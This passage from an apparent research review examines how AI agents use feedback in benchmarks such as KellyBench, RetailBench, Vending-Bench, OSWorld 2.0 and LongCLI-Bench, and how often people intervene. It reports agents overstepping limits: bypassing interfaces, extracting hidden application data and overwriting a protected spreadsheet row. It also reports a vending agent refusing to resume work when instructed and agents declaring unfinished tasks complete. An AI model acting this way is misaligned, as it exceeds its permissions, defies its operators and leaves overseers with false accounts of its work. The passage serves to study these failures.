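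The modeller's profit is weak evidence that the market was beatable. The modeller's own probabilities implied a 38 percent chance of losing money over those 39 bets, and the profit is one person's result in one season. The paper also overstates how well Dixon-Coles did, saying in one passage that it beat every language model when the paper's tables show it behind GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

Even if the betting market was so efficient that no profit was possible, agents could still have detected this and cut their stakes to pennies instead of losing half their money.

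The bookmakers' margin of 5.3 percent is a more serious objection. Grady and colleagues answer that the models typically lost more than 10 percent, so the margin alone cannot explain the losses. But a bettor pays the margin on every pound staked, and the total staked over a season may be many times their starting money. A bettor with no insight who placed 200 bets of 5 percent of their current balance would lose about 39 percent on average from the margin alone. With stakes of about 1.2 percent, they would lose roughly what Opus 4.6 did. The margin can therefore explain moderate losses, but not bankruptcy by itself, because a bettor who always stakes a fixed fraction of their remaining money never quite runs out.

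The margin matters less when judging how well agents monitor themselves. The agents could calculate it from the odds they saw before betting, and a competent agent should have included it when deciding whether it had an advantage.

### One season, and what the models remembered

All 25 runs used the same season, which had many goals and few draws, so a forecasting method unsuited to those conditions would have done badly in every run that used it. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this and give cost as a reason, since a single run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. One season is enough to observe an agent ignoring its own diagnosis, but too little to rank similar models reliably.

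KellyBench requires a bet each matchday so that agents work on their forecasts instead of sitting out the season. Penny bets satisfy this rule, so it can explain almost none of the losses. But it does make stopping, the right decision, less natural, because an agent has to realise that a token bet is the closest it can get to not betting.

The models may also have known the results, because the season finished before their training data ended. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but that it had to rely on its forecasting model. The agents had been warned that they would lose their whole balance if they did not follow a rule-based strategy. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents used remembered results, and they point out that the models lost money anyway. Using remembered results should have improved the returns, so it cannot explain the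 losses.

But the warning against cheating may have made the agents less adaptive. Opus 4.6 may have been obeying it when it followed a forecast it had just called implausible. If so, some of the apparent knowledge-action gaps were a reasonable response to the instructions. An agent could still have changed its rule and then followed the new one, as the Opus 4.6 agent with the rebuilt model did. Grady and colleagues plan a version that uses matches that have not been played yet, which would remove the need for the warning.

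### Attempts to help the agents

Low scores can also result from a poor harness or missing knowledge. Grady and colleagues tested both possibilities with three runs of Opus 4.6 for each change. They first gave it a research report and more than 30 academic papers on football forecasting and betting. They then kept this material and replaced the harness used for the main results with Claude Code. Average returns got slightly worse in both cases. Agents read the research report but did not read all the papers thoroughly. The main change in their behavior was that they used Dixon-Coles more often, although newer methods handle changes in team strength better.

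A third change was more successful. People with experience at betting funds had written 45 criteria for judging a strategy, worth 52 points in total. The criteria asked, for example, whether the agent used a fraction of the Kelly stake, whether it had a special method for promoted teams, and whether it allowed for the chance that a pattern in past data was a coincidence. In the main experiment, average scores ranged from 8.8 percent for Gemini to 26.5 percent for Opus 4.6. The experienced modeller's strategy scored 73.1 percent.

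Runs with high scores had better returns and went bankrupt less often. About 8 percent of runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55 percent of those with 5 points or fewer. This link is partly built into the scoring, because some of the points are for sensible stakes.

When Opus 4.6 could read the criteria, its score rose to 55.0 percent and its average loss shrank to 0.7 percent. With only three runs, the smaller loss could be luck, but the higher score suggests that the model can build a more careful strategy but does not do so by default. Ye's short policy had a similar effect on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek in the meeting experiment. In both cases, people who already knew what a good approach looked like wrote the instructions, and the Opus 4.6 agents still did not follow all of them.

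## Simulated shops and unfamiliar environments

A betting agent in KellyBench gets its results automatically after every matchday, but people running most businesses have to look for theirs. A shopkeeper who wants to know why a product has stopped selling has to check its price, stock and reviews, and the cause may be a decision made weeks earlier. Agents that run simulated shops also persist with failing approaches, often because they never look up the results that would reveal the failure. In tests where agents have to discover the hidden rules of an unfamiliar environment, some stop too early instead.

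### The RetailBench supermarket

In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated supermarket with up to 96 products. Each product has five suppliers, which differ in price and quality. Orders take up to seven days to arrive, unsold stock expires, and the store pays rent every day. It closes after failing to pay rent for five days in a row.

Demand follows a formula fitted to real grocery records from the 1990s. On each day, every customer buys product j with probability

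p_j = exp(U_j) / (1 + Σ exp(U_i)),

where U_j is the product's appeal and the sum covers all the products. Appeal depends on the price, recent reviews and competing products in the same category. In the hardest version it also depends on news events. Sales cannot exceed the stock on hand.

This feedback is much less noisy than betting results. In one example, about 30,000 customers visit per day and buy about 400 packs of one brand of tissues. Random variation in individual purchases would typically change that figure by only 20 packs, so a fall of 80 would be a clear signal, although daily traffic also varies. Finding the cause is harder, because sales may fall after a price rise, a competing product's discount or bad reviews of goods from a cheap supplier.

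The March 2026 version of the study tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows how long the store stayed open. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which has results only for the easy version. The figures for an idle store are this report's own calculations, which assume the store buys and sells nothing and pays rent until its money runs out.

| Version | Starting money | Daily rent | Idle store | Average of seven models | Hand-written policy |
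|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 5 product categories | 10,000 | 250 | about 45 days | 52 days | 180 days |
| Middle: 20 categories | 50,000 | 1,000 | about 55 days | 46 days | 180 days |
| Hard: 20 categories, news, changing suppliers | 50,000 | 1,000 | about 55 days | 45 days | 180 days |

In the two harder versions, the average agent went out of business sooner than a store that did nothing. The idle store is a fairer comparison than the hand-written policy's 180 days, because that policy could see information hidden from the agents. Any agent could have compared itself with the idle store using its balance and the rent. If an agent had less money on day 20 than it would have had after only paying rent, it should at least have checked whether its stock was worth the difference.

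### Results the agents did not look up

Customers returned about 11 percent of what the agents sold in the easy version and about 18 percent in the hard version, compared with less than 1 percent under the hand-written policy. A supplier's quality is hidden, so an agent can judge it only from returns and reviews. On average, agents checked the stock levels of products in their daily plans on 95 percent of days, but checked return rates on 42 percent and reviews on only 13 percent.

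An agent that checks stock but not returns will see an empty shelf and may reorder from the same poor supplier. It persists with a failing approach because it hasn't seen the returns, and it need not be attached to the supplier or resistant to correction. Runs in which agents read more reviews also had higher sales, though this may be because stronger models both read more reviews and sell more.

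Agents sometimes made up information they could have looked up. In one run, a tool required a calendar date, but the agent knew only that it was day 14. It assumed the simulation had begun on 1 January 2023 and requested data for 13 and 14 January. The store had opened in September 1991, and the agent could have used another tool to find the current date.

Agents could also read the feedback and still respond badly. One agent noted that customers were returning about a quarter of its soup and that sales had fallen after a price rise. It planned to lower the price, which could help sales but would do nothing about the returns. In the same plan, it wrote that ordering more tissues was not feasible and left its reorder list empty, yet it ordered 800 packs of tissues that day.

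Some actions were much worse. Kimi K2 ordered 18,000 units of one product in a single call and raised a price from 0.25 to 999 in another. Zhang and colleagues found more than 300 such orders and price changes across all the runs. Simple limits in the harness could block most of them, and could also have blocked the £251 bet in KellyBench.

### Separating strategy from execution

Zhang and colleagues propose a two-stage routine called Evolving Strategy & Execution. At the start of each simulated day, the agent studies the results and may revise its strategy, but it cannot place orders or change prices. It can act only in the second stage, when the strategy is fixed. This separation is meant to stop the agent from rewriting its plan in response to every small event.

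The main comparison was with a daily review, which the agent writes at the end of each day and carries into the next. In the easy version, the eight models kept the store open for an average of 56.0 days with the new routine and 51.0 with the daily review. With the new routine, they also sold about 25 percent more goods per day, and a smaller share of their stock expired.

The gain of five days is small compared with the 180 days the hand-written policy lasted, and it was uneven across models. Five models lasted longer with the new routine and three closed sooner. GPT-5.2 gained 17 days and Grok gained 13, together three quarters of the total gain. GPT-5.2's average equals its maximum under every routine, which suggests that it was run only once with each.

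Zhang and colleagues describe the strategy as fixed during the second stage, but they told the agent to treat it as a reference and allowed it to skip, change or add actions. The gain may therefore come mostly from a separate daily review of the data, not from the fixed strategy.

They also argue that agents fail because their detailed plans are unstable, which would be the opposite of persistence. They scored each day's plan from 0 to 1 for similarity to the previous day's, then measured how much that score varied over time. The average variation was 0.05 to 0.19 for broad strategies and 0.14 to 0.31 for detailed plans.

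This measure has a serious flaw. It would count an agent that replaced its whole plan every day as perfectly stable, because the agent's similarity score would stay at zero. The comparison between broad and detailed plans is also unreliable, because a language model judged similarity for one and a formula for overlapping lists measured it for the other.

Other evidence does support treating strategy and execution as separate problems. *EcoGym* (2026) tested eleven models in three simulated economies, including a vending business. No model was best in all three, and models had clear weaknesses in either strategy or execution.

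### Newer models in the same shop

In a June 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues tested seven newer models with 30,000 in starting money and a daily rent of 600. They reported only each model's best run, which makes the results look better than typical. They compared only existing agent routines and left out the one they had proposed in March.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the store open for all 180 days. Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four models lasted between 58 and 73. If the closing rule was the same as before, an idle store would have closed after about 55 days, so those four did little better than doing nothing.

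Even the two surviving agents lost money. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of about 24,351, 19 percent less than it started with, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished with 10,121. A hand-written policy with access to hidden information reached 131,510. Still, the store paid 108,000 in rent over the 180 days, so GPT-5.5 covered most of its costs. The KellyBench agents could have kept nearly all their money by making penny bets, but a shop agent has to find a workable strategy because it owes rent even while it waits.

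The revision also measured whether agents checked all the relevant information before ordering or changing a price. GPT-5.5 did so for 97 percent of these actions, while Grok-4.3 never did. GPT-5.5 seems to have largely overcome the problem of unread feedback, but its return rate was still 6.5 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the hand-written policy. Zhang and colleagues found that agents tend to favour cheap suppliers and often fail to follow up on the delayed effects of earlier decisions.

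### A breakdown at a vending machine

An earlier simulation shows how a single false belief can distort all the feedback that follows. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Each agent ordered stock by email and sent a second agent to fill the machine.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the other models, but one of its runs collapsed after about 18 simulated days:

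1. The agent assumed that an order had arrived when it had not, and told the second agent to stock the machine. This produced an error because the goods were not there.
2. It wrongly believed that ten days without sales meant the business had failed. The actual rule was ten days in a row of unpaid fees.
3. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then declared the business closed.
4. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. The agent concluded that someone was taking its money illegally and tried to report this to the FBI.
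5. When the harness told it to continue its mission, it refused because it considered the business dead.

The agent had good feedback throughout. The error indicated that the goods were missing, another tool would have shown what was in storage, and the agent still had most of its money. The continued fee was evidence that the business was open, but the agent interpreted it as theft because it had already decided the business was closed. It stopped much too early, and stopping did not end the fees because the simulation had no way to close a business.

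Lost context is probably not the main explanation for such breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when an agent broke down and when its context window filled up.

These results are now out of date. Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2, in which agents run the business for a simulated year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning the initial $500 into about $8,000 on average. This suggests that such collapses have become rare in the best models, though the final balance doesn't measure how quickly an agent notices a bad decision.

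### Shops that run for a year

In more recent simulations, agents have made large profits but still have trouble with delayed feedback. *MerchantBench*, from July 2026, has agents run an online store for 365 days, with refunds, bad reviews and penalties that arrive well after the decisions that caused them. In 48 runs with eight models, the best setup ended with 27.3 percent of the average net assets that people achieved. Some agents gradually stopped acting, while others kept acting but did not respond to the delayed results.

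GPT-5.4 disengaged in a similar way when it managed a simulated company's finances. An agent that disengages is hard to classify as persisting or quitting, because it leaves the old prices and suppliers in place, so the failing approach continues, but the agent no longer does anything to support that approach.

The strongest models can nevertheless make a lot of money in such an environment. In *E-Commerce Bench*, from August 2026, eighteen models ran several online stores for a year while negotiating with other parties and coping with market events. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 into 1,431,425. This shows that an agent can run a simulated business for a year, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol would outperform people in *MerchantBench*, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways.

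### Discovering hidden rules

When an agent does badly in a simulated shop, it is hard to tell whether it failed to learn from feedback or lacked business skill. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by placing agents in environments whose rules they can learn only through experiments.

In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a 10 by 10 board and lands on letters that change its score or energy. The letter A, for example, adds 2 points if the number of steps so far is divisible by 3 and otherwise subtracts 1. The letter E adds the column number minus the row number. After 50 steps, the agent must state the rule for each of five letters. In another environment, it feeds pairs of letter sequences into a machine and works out the five rules that transform them. The last environment is a genetics laboratory for an alien species with three copies of every gene.

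Luo and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, as agents that could write notes and run Python programs. All five did worse than human participants, and the sequence task was the hardest for them. A language model graded the answers.

Luo and colleagues also let agents decide when to stop and submit an answer. Every model then made at least two thirds fewer tool calls in the sequence task. Qwen3-235B went from 99 calls to 25, and its score fell by 6.4 points. This looks like premature completion, since the agent could have continued its experiments without a score penalty.

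Stopping early did not always hurt. In the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3's calls fell from 71 to 12, and it scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points when it could choose when to stop, even though its calls fell from 69 to 33. Luo and colleagues attribute this gain to a fixed limit that was too low, but extra exploration is an unlikely explanation because the agent made fewer calls. Some agents apparently got little they could use from further experiments.

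Giving GLM-4.5 more steps did not reliably help either. Its Mystery Grid score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150, and its genetics score was highest with the fewest steps. The harness may be part of the reason, because it discarded the oldest messages once the context held 200. Runs with the most steps allowed averaged between 182 and 352 tool calls, depending on the environment, and each call adds at least two messages. An agent could therefore have lost its record of early experiments unless it had written them down.

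Luo and colleagues got better results from a routine that clears the history when the context is nearly full and prompts the agent to reread its notes. This supports the idea that a cluttered context makes updating harder. But the benefit may not come from removing old mistakes, because the routine also prompts the agent to use information it might otherwise have lost.

### Whether longer tasks caused the failures

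Luo and colleagues argue that agents fail more because the task is long than because the individual rules are difficult. They varied the number of letters in Mystery Grid from one to five and measured GLM-4.5's score as a percentage of the maximum. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, converts this percentage into an average number of rules.

| Letters on the board | Score as a share of the maximum | Equivalent number of rules found |
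|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 |

From two letters to five, the agent earned credit for the same amount of knowledge, so almost all of the steep fall in its percentage comes from dividing a constant score by a larger maximum. If longer tasks had overwhelmed the agent, it should have found fewer rules as letters were added. The results fit an agent that occasionally works out one easy rule and almost never finds a second. They are weak evidence that length caused its poor performance.

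### In-context locking

Luo and colleagues trace many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent fixes on an early assumption or habit and keeps exploring within a narrow range. They drew this idea from reading the records of runs and support it with a measurement of token entropy. Dead-end searches had a similar effect in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

Token entropy shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If p_i is the probability the model gives to each possible token, the entropy is

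H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Entropy is zero when the model gives one next token all the probability, and 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. In all three environments, GLM-4.5's median entropy fell during a run and then rose slightly near the end. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of locking, and the late rise as uncertainty while the model writes its final answer.

But entropy should also fall in a successful run, because an agent that has found the right rule has good reason to be more certain. Repeated calls to the same tools also make text easier to predict, because the calls share a format. The measurement covers only one model and does not compare successful runs with failed ones, so it cannot distinguish a fixed false belief from learning or repetition.

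A more direct test would record the agent's hypothesis before each experiment and check whether it changes when the result contradicts it. The experiments on earlier errors and dead ends suggest that in-context locking may well be common, but the entropy curve adds very little to that evidence.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the rise in scores

Newer models score much higher than older ones on another test of learning from feedback, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to try actions, see how the screen changes, and work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves.

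People can solve every environment. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March launch, scored 0.50 percent, according to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the fair basis for comparison with earlier models.

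This rise is good evidence that the best models have become much better at updating, because an agent given no instructions can make little progress unless it uses the results of its own actions. But better perception and planning would also raise the score, and companies have had time since March to train models on similar games.

The harness also made a large difference. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, 37 points higher, on a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same, so the gain must come from what the harness let it do or remember. An agent that seems unable to learn from feedback may be able to do so with a better record of what it has already tried.

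ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about whether agents can detect a hopeless task, and almost none about whether they would stop working on one. People can solve every game, so giving up is never the right decision. An agent that cannot give up could get a perfect score and still spend a week on an impossible software repair.

### What each environment can test

| Environment | Length | Feedback | Cost of persisting | Could the agent quit? |
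|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailBench | Up to 180 simulated days | Moderately noisy, often delayed, and mostly available on request | Rent, expired stock and returns | No |
| Vending-Bench | Months, or a year in the newer version | Varying sales, clear errors and delivery delays | $2 a day and unsold stock | No, and fees continued if it tried |
| UltraHorizon | 25 or 50 experiments in the standard version | Immediate and consistent, but hard to interpret | None beyond the use of tools | Yes, in one version |
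| ARC-AGI-3 | A series of short games | Immediate and visible | A lower score for extra actions | Never worthwhile |

The simulated shops come closest to real work because persisting costs money and the agent has to investigate its own results. But they give the agent no good way to quit. A human owner could close a failing shop and keep the remaining money, while an agent in RetailBench can only cut its orders and keep paying rent. If a store runs out of money on day 60, the cause may be poor skill, missed feedback or a sensible decision to keep going while there was still a chance.

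UltraHorizon is the only one of these benchmarks that lets agents choose when to stop, but it does not penalize them for continuing, so it is much better at detecting when they stop too early than when they stop too late. A shop simulation could test for both errors by letting the agent sell its stock, close the store and keep the proceeds. Some stores would need to be profitable if managed well and others would need to lose money however well they were managed, because otherwise agents could score well by always closing or always staying open.

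## Records of agent runs, and how often people step in

One agent might fail a task by repeating a broken command all night, while another fails the same task by stopping after ten minutes with half the work undone. To tell such runs apart, researchers read the logs, which record every action and its result, and label each failed run, for example as a "planning error".

### How researchers label a run

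People can read only a small share of these logs, so a language model, known as a judge, often labels the rest. Researchers then compare the judge's labels with a person's on a sample of runs. A common measure of agreement is kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of runs on which two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

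The correction for chance matters because one label is often much more common than the others. Suppose two people each call 60 percent of failures planning errors and split the rest evenly between two other labels. They would agree on 44 percent of runs even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions. A kappa of 0.61 would then mean that they agreed on 78 percent of runs.

Researchers can use labels to count how often a type of failure occurs and where in a run it appears, but not to establish its cause. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants to know the cost of a cancelled order. The agent finds the figure, $365.42, and writes that it will report it after visiting the Video Games page. It never reports the figure, and the run ends at the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues label this as an early mistake that persisted, but they explain a nearly identical example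 as a loss of memory. The cancelled-order failure could also be a knowledge-action gap, since the agent stated the right answer and the right plan.

Choosing between these explanations would require rerunning the task from the same point with one change, such as adding a reminder of the figure. Verifiers that locate the faulty step, covered in a later section, don't remove the need for this test.

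### HORIZON: what happens as tasks get longer

The examples above come from HORIZON, the April 2026 benchmark in which Wang and colleagues defined a task's intrinsic horizon. They lengthened tasks by adding steps the agent could not skip, or by combining several short tasks into one. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, an operating system, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

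The judge sorted the failures into seven categories:

- Environment: the agent misses or misreads a change in its surroundings, or carries on as if a failed command had worked.
- Instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent ignores part of it.
- Planning error: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- History error accumulation: an early mistake carries over into later steps.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context.
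- False assumption: the agent treats a guess as fact.
- Memory limitation: the information is no longer in the context.

| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Most common labels among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | Planning 74.9%, environment 11.3%, memory 6.2% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | Planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory 15.1% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | Planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |
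| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | Planning 94.9% |

Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92.6 percent of runs at the shortest length, then in 40.7, 25.9 and 7.4 percent as the tasks grew. Claude's success rate fell from 96.3 to 3.7 percent. The web and operating-system curves may exaggerate the decline slightly, because Wang and colleagues built those tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had already solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably lucky.

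The model wrote its whole plan before the robot arms moved and got no feedback as they moved, so the results are not evidence about how it uses feedback. Almost any failure in that setup would look like a planning error.

The operating-system tasks are more relevant, and the two models failed at them for different reasons. Environment failures made up 44.3 percent of Claude's failures, while GPT's were mostly planning errors (57.7 percent) and memory limitations (24.6 percent). Claude might benefit more from clearer error messages, and GPT from better notes. However, some captions attribute these results to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear which models produced them.

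Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their published figures cannot confirm this, because they break failures down by domain and by model but not by task length. The figures also conflict. In one chart, memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5 percent of failures, but the results for the two models imply about 15 percent.

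The labels are moderately reliable. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61. Agreement between the judge and one human labeller was higher, at 0.84 on 40 runs, which may mean that the judge's labels reflect that person's reading of the categories. With only 40 runs across seven categories, there are also very few examples of the rarer labels.

HORIZON's categories do not separate stopping too early from stopping too late. Its "false assumption" category covers both quitting prematurely and repeating an action forever. Repetition can also count as "history error accumulation", but the judge gave that label to only 0.1 percent of operating-system failures and to none elsewhere. Repeated actions may be rare, or the judge may have given them other labels.

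### Earlier counts of repeated actions

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) labelled failures in runs where several agents worked together. About 16 percent of the labelled failures were repeated steps, and about another 12 percent were cases where agents did not recognise the conditions for ending their work. Some of this may be specific to teams, since agents can keep each other busy by exchanging messages.

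*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, classifies failed runs by two models working alone. A late 2023 version of GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Failures from abandoning the task too early rose from 8 to 16. The fall in repetition is unlikely to be chance, but the rise in early abandonment could be, given the small samples.

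More recent evidence suggests that this change has continued. Kraishan found that agents almost never repeated a call with identical arguments, and the strongest agents in 2026 often leave long tasks unfinished with most of their budget unused.

### OSWorld 2.0: partial progress and missing checks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gave agents 108 office and professional tasks on a desktop computer. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records, an earlier report and a policy document, while a new email changes what it should claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

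Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent gets partial credit for the ones it passes, but completes the task only if it meets all the requirements. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 percent and had an average partial score of 49.5 percent.

In a closer analysis of agent behaviour, between 50.0 and 67.6 percent of each model's runs made some progress but did not fully solve the task. Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

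The step counts roughly show how many runs stopped early. Agents could take up to 500 steps, where one step could include several tool calls, but GPT-5.5 averaged 95. At most 19 percent of its runs could have reached the limit, because otherwise the average would be higher. Subtracting those runs and the 13 percent that succeeded leaves at least 68 percent that ended before the limit with the task incomplete. The same calculation for Opus 4.8, which averaged 103 steps, gives at least 59 percent.

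In most of these, the agent probably declared the task finished too early, though crashes and justified decisions to quit would count too. A higher step limit is unlikely to help an agent that has already declared the task finished. GPT-5.5 completed about 14 percent of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

XLANG Lab and collaborators found that these agents stopped with work left to do because they often failed to check the properties that mattered, or noticed an error and submitted the work anyway. Checking took up 9.8 percent of the agents' activity, and recovering from or repairing mistakes took up less than 7 percent. An agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair, but these agents had plenty, since they left most of their tasks incomplete.

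In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the rules while the agent worked. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one colleague's approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Both spreadsheets could look finished to someone who had not read the messages.

Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio files and used up the remaining space, an example of the knowledge-action gap.

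Agents that met an obstacle sometimes worked around it instead of stopping or asking for help. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, they bypassed the normal interface in about 33 percent of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14 percent. Such shortcuts can be an effective way to adapt, but in an unattended run no one can object before the agent takes them.

The behaviour analysis used one run per model, and most of its examples come from researchers reading individual logs. It is good evidence that these failures occur, but it cannot show how many tasks an agent would complete if it checked its work more thoroughly.

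### LongCLI-Bench: what test results and human guidance add

That question is easier to answer when an agent gets a second chance after seeing its results. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 programming tasks selected from more than 1,000 candidates. The tasks average over 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes. Working alone, the best agents passed 16.7 percent of attempts, where a pass meant meeting every requirement without breaking anything that already worked.

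Feng and colleagues also scored how many of the new requirements each agent met. Depending on the agent, 38.3 to 65.0 percent of runs scored below 30 percent. More than half of runs scored that low for only four of the nine agents, although the paper describes most tasks as stalling early. Among runs that missed at least one new requirement, about 48 to 74 percent scored below 30 percent, depending on the agent.

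An agent can get a low score without having stopped early. The tests measure the finished code, so an agent could work for the full time on a bad design and score only 10 percent. Because later parts of a task often depend on earlier ones, one unresolved problem near the start could also cause many tests to fail.

Feng and colleagues read the logs of 50 failed runs and found a common loop, in which the agent makes a superficial change, reruns the same command, gets the same error and repeats this until it runs out of steps. They do not report how many runs this affected. The agents using Codex or Claude Code ran for only 9 to 18 minutes on average, so many runs may have ended well before any limit.

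They then tried several ways of helping two of the agents. The table shows the share of tasks passed.

| Setting | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt alone | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| At least one success in three separate attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Three rounds, with test results after each | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| A human plan at the start | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human guidance when the agent asks for it | 45.0% | 58.3% |
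| Both a plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Feng and colleagues call the setting with test results "self-correction" and describe its gains as marginal compared with human help, but their own figures are more favourable. Test results alone raised the pass rate by 25.0 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38.3 for Opus. Human help, in the form of a plan and guidance together, raised it by 35.0 and 45.0 points, so test results alone produced 71 and 85 percent of that gain. With only 20 tasks, the remaining difference amounts to one or two tasks per agent.

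Extra attempts cannot explain most of the gain from showing agents their test results. Three separate attempts without feedback solved 20.0 and 25.0 percent of tasks, about half as many as three rounds with feedback. Part of the difference may come from agents building on their earlier work instead of starting again. Still, these agents could evidently fix many of their mistakes once an outside check had found them.

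The name "self-correction" is slightly misleading because the harness ran the tests and supplied the results, so the agent did not have to detect that its work was unfinished. The experiment therefore measured updating but not detection. An unattended agent would get the same benefit only if someone had written good tests in advance, or if the agent wrote and ran them itself.

Further rounds could also break existing functions. With Opus 4.6, the share of tasks in which all the existing functions still worked rose to 95 percent in the second round, then fell to 90 percent in the third. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the share reached 100 percent without a similar drop.

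Unlike an ordinary interruption, human guidance came when the agent asked for it. The agent could ask up to three times per task, and the person would explain the next steps but refuse to write code. Without an initial plan, GPT-5.3-Codex asked 2.7 times on average and Opus 2.4. Agents that rarely stop to ask in other tests may ask more readily when the option is clear.

### How often people step in

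OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents in their ordinary work. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group "involved 1 or more interventions".

Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI used an agent to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If unattended failures are harder to classify than supervised successes, leaving out the uncertain cases would raise the reported success rates.

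A person's involvement in a run also does not mean that the agent needed help. A researcher may step in to get an agent out of a dead end, or just to change the colour of a chart. OpenAI says that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks, but it does not report how many of the successful runs would have failed without it.

Close supervision is getting harder to provide. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every one of human labour, and a person cannot watch three agents closely all day and also do their own work.

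Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a wider group of users. It analyses millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, new users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of their sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

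Experienced users also interrupted more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions behind them, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study. New users have less reason to interrupt because they approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. A rise in interruptions is therefore not evidence that the agent got worse.

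Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a company blog post about the same study, lists missing technical context as the reason for 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, the agent seemed stuck or slow. So in about one interruption in six, a person may have noticed a failing approach before the agent did. The true share could be higher, because some people may have supplied missing context after watching the agent fail without it.

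Claude Code also stops on its own. CFA UK reports that on the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. According to Darwin, the most common reason for pausing was offering a choice between approaches (35 percent), followed by gathering diagnostic information (21 percent) and clarifying a vague request (13 percent).

These pauses count as stopping, but most of the listed reasons concern uncertainty about what the user wants, not a failing approach. The data also cover only the pauses that happened. When an agent should have asked for help but did not, the failure can be counted only if someone interrupts the agent or later finds the mistake.

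### Estimating success without people

A run that succeeds only because a person stepped in still counts as a success in the record, even if the agent would otherwise have kept going in the wrong direction for hours. A success rate that includes such runs overstates how often the agent would succeed alone.

The size of the overstatement depends on how many of the interventions were necessary. Let S be the success rate with people available, i the share of successes that involved an intervention, and u the share of those that would have succeeded anyway. If runs that failed with help would also have failed without it, the unattended success rate is

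S × (1 − i × (1 − u)).

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 60 percent of runs, and people intervene in half of those successes. Without help, it would succeed in 30 percent of runs if every intervention was necessary, 45 percent if half were, and 60 percent if none were.

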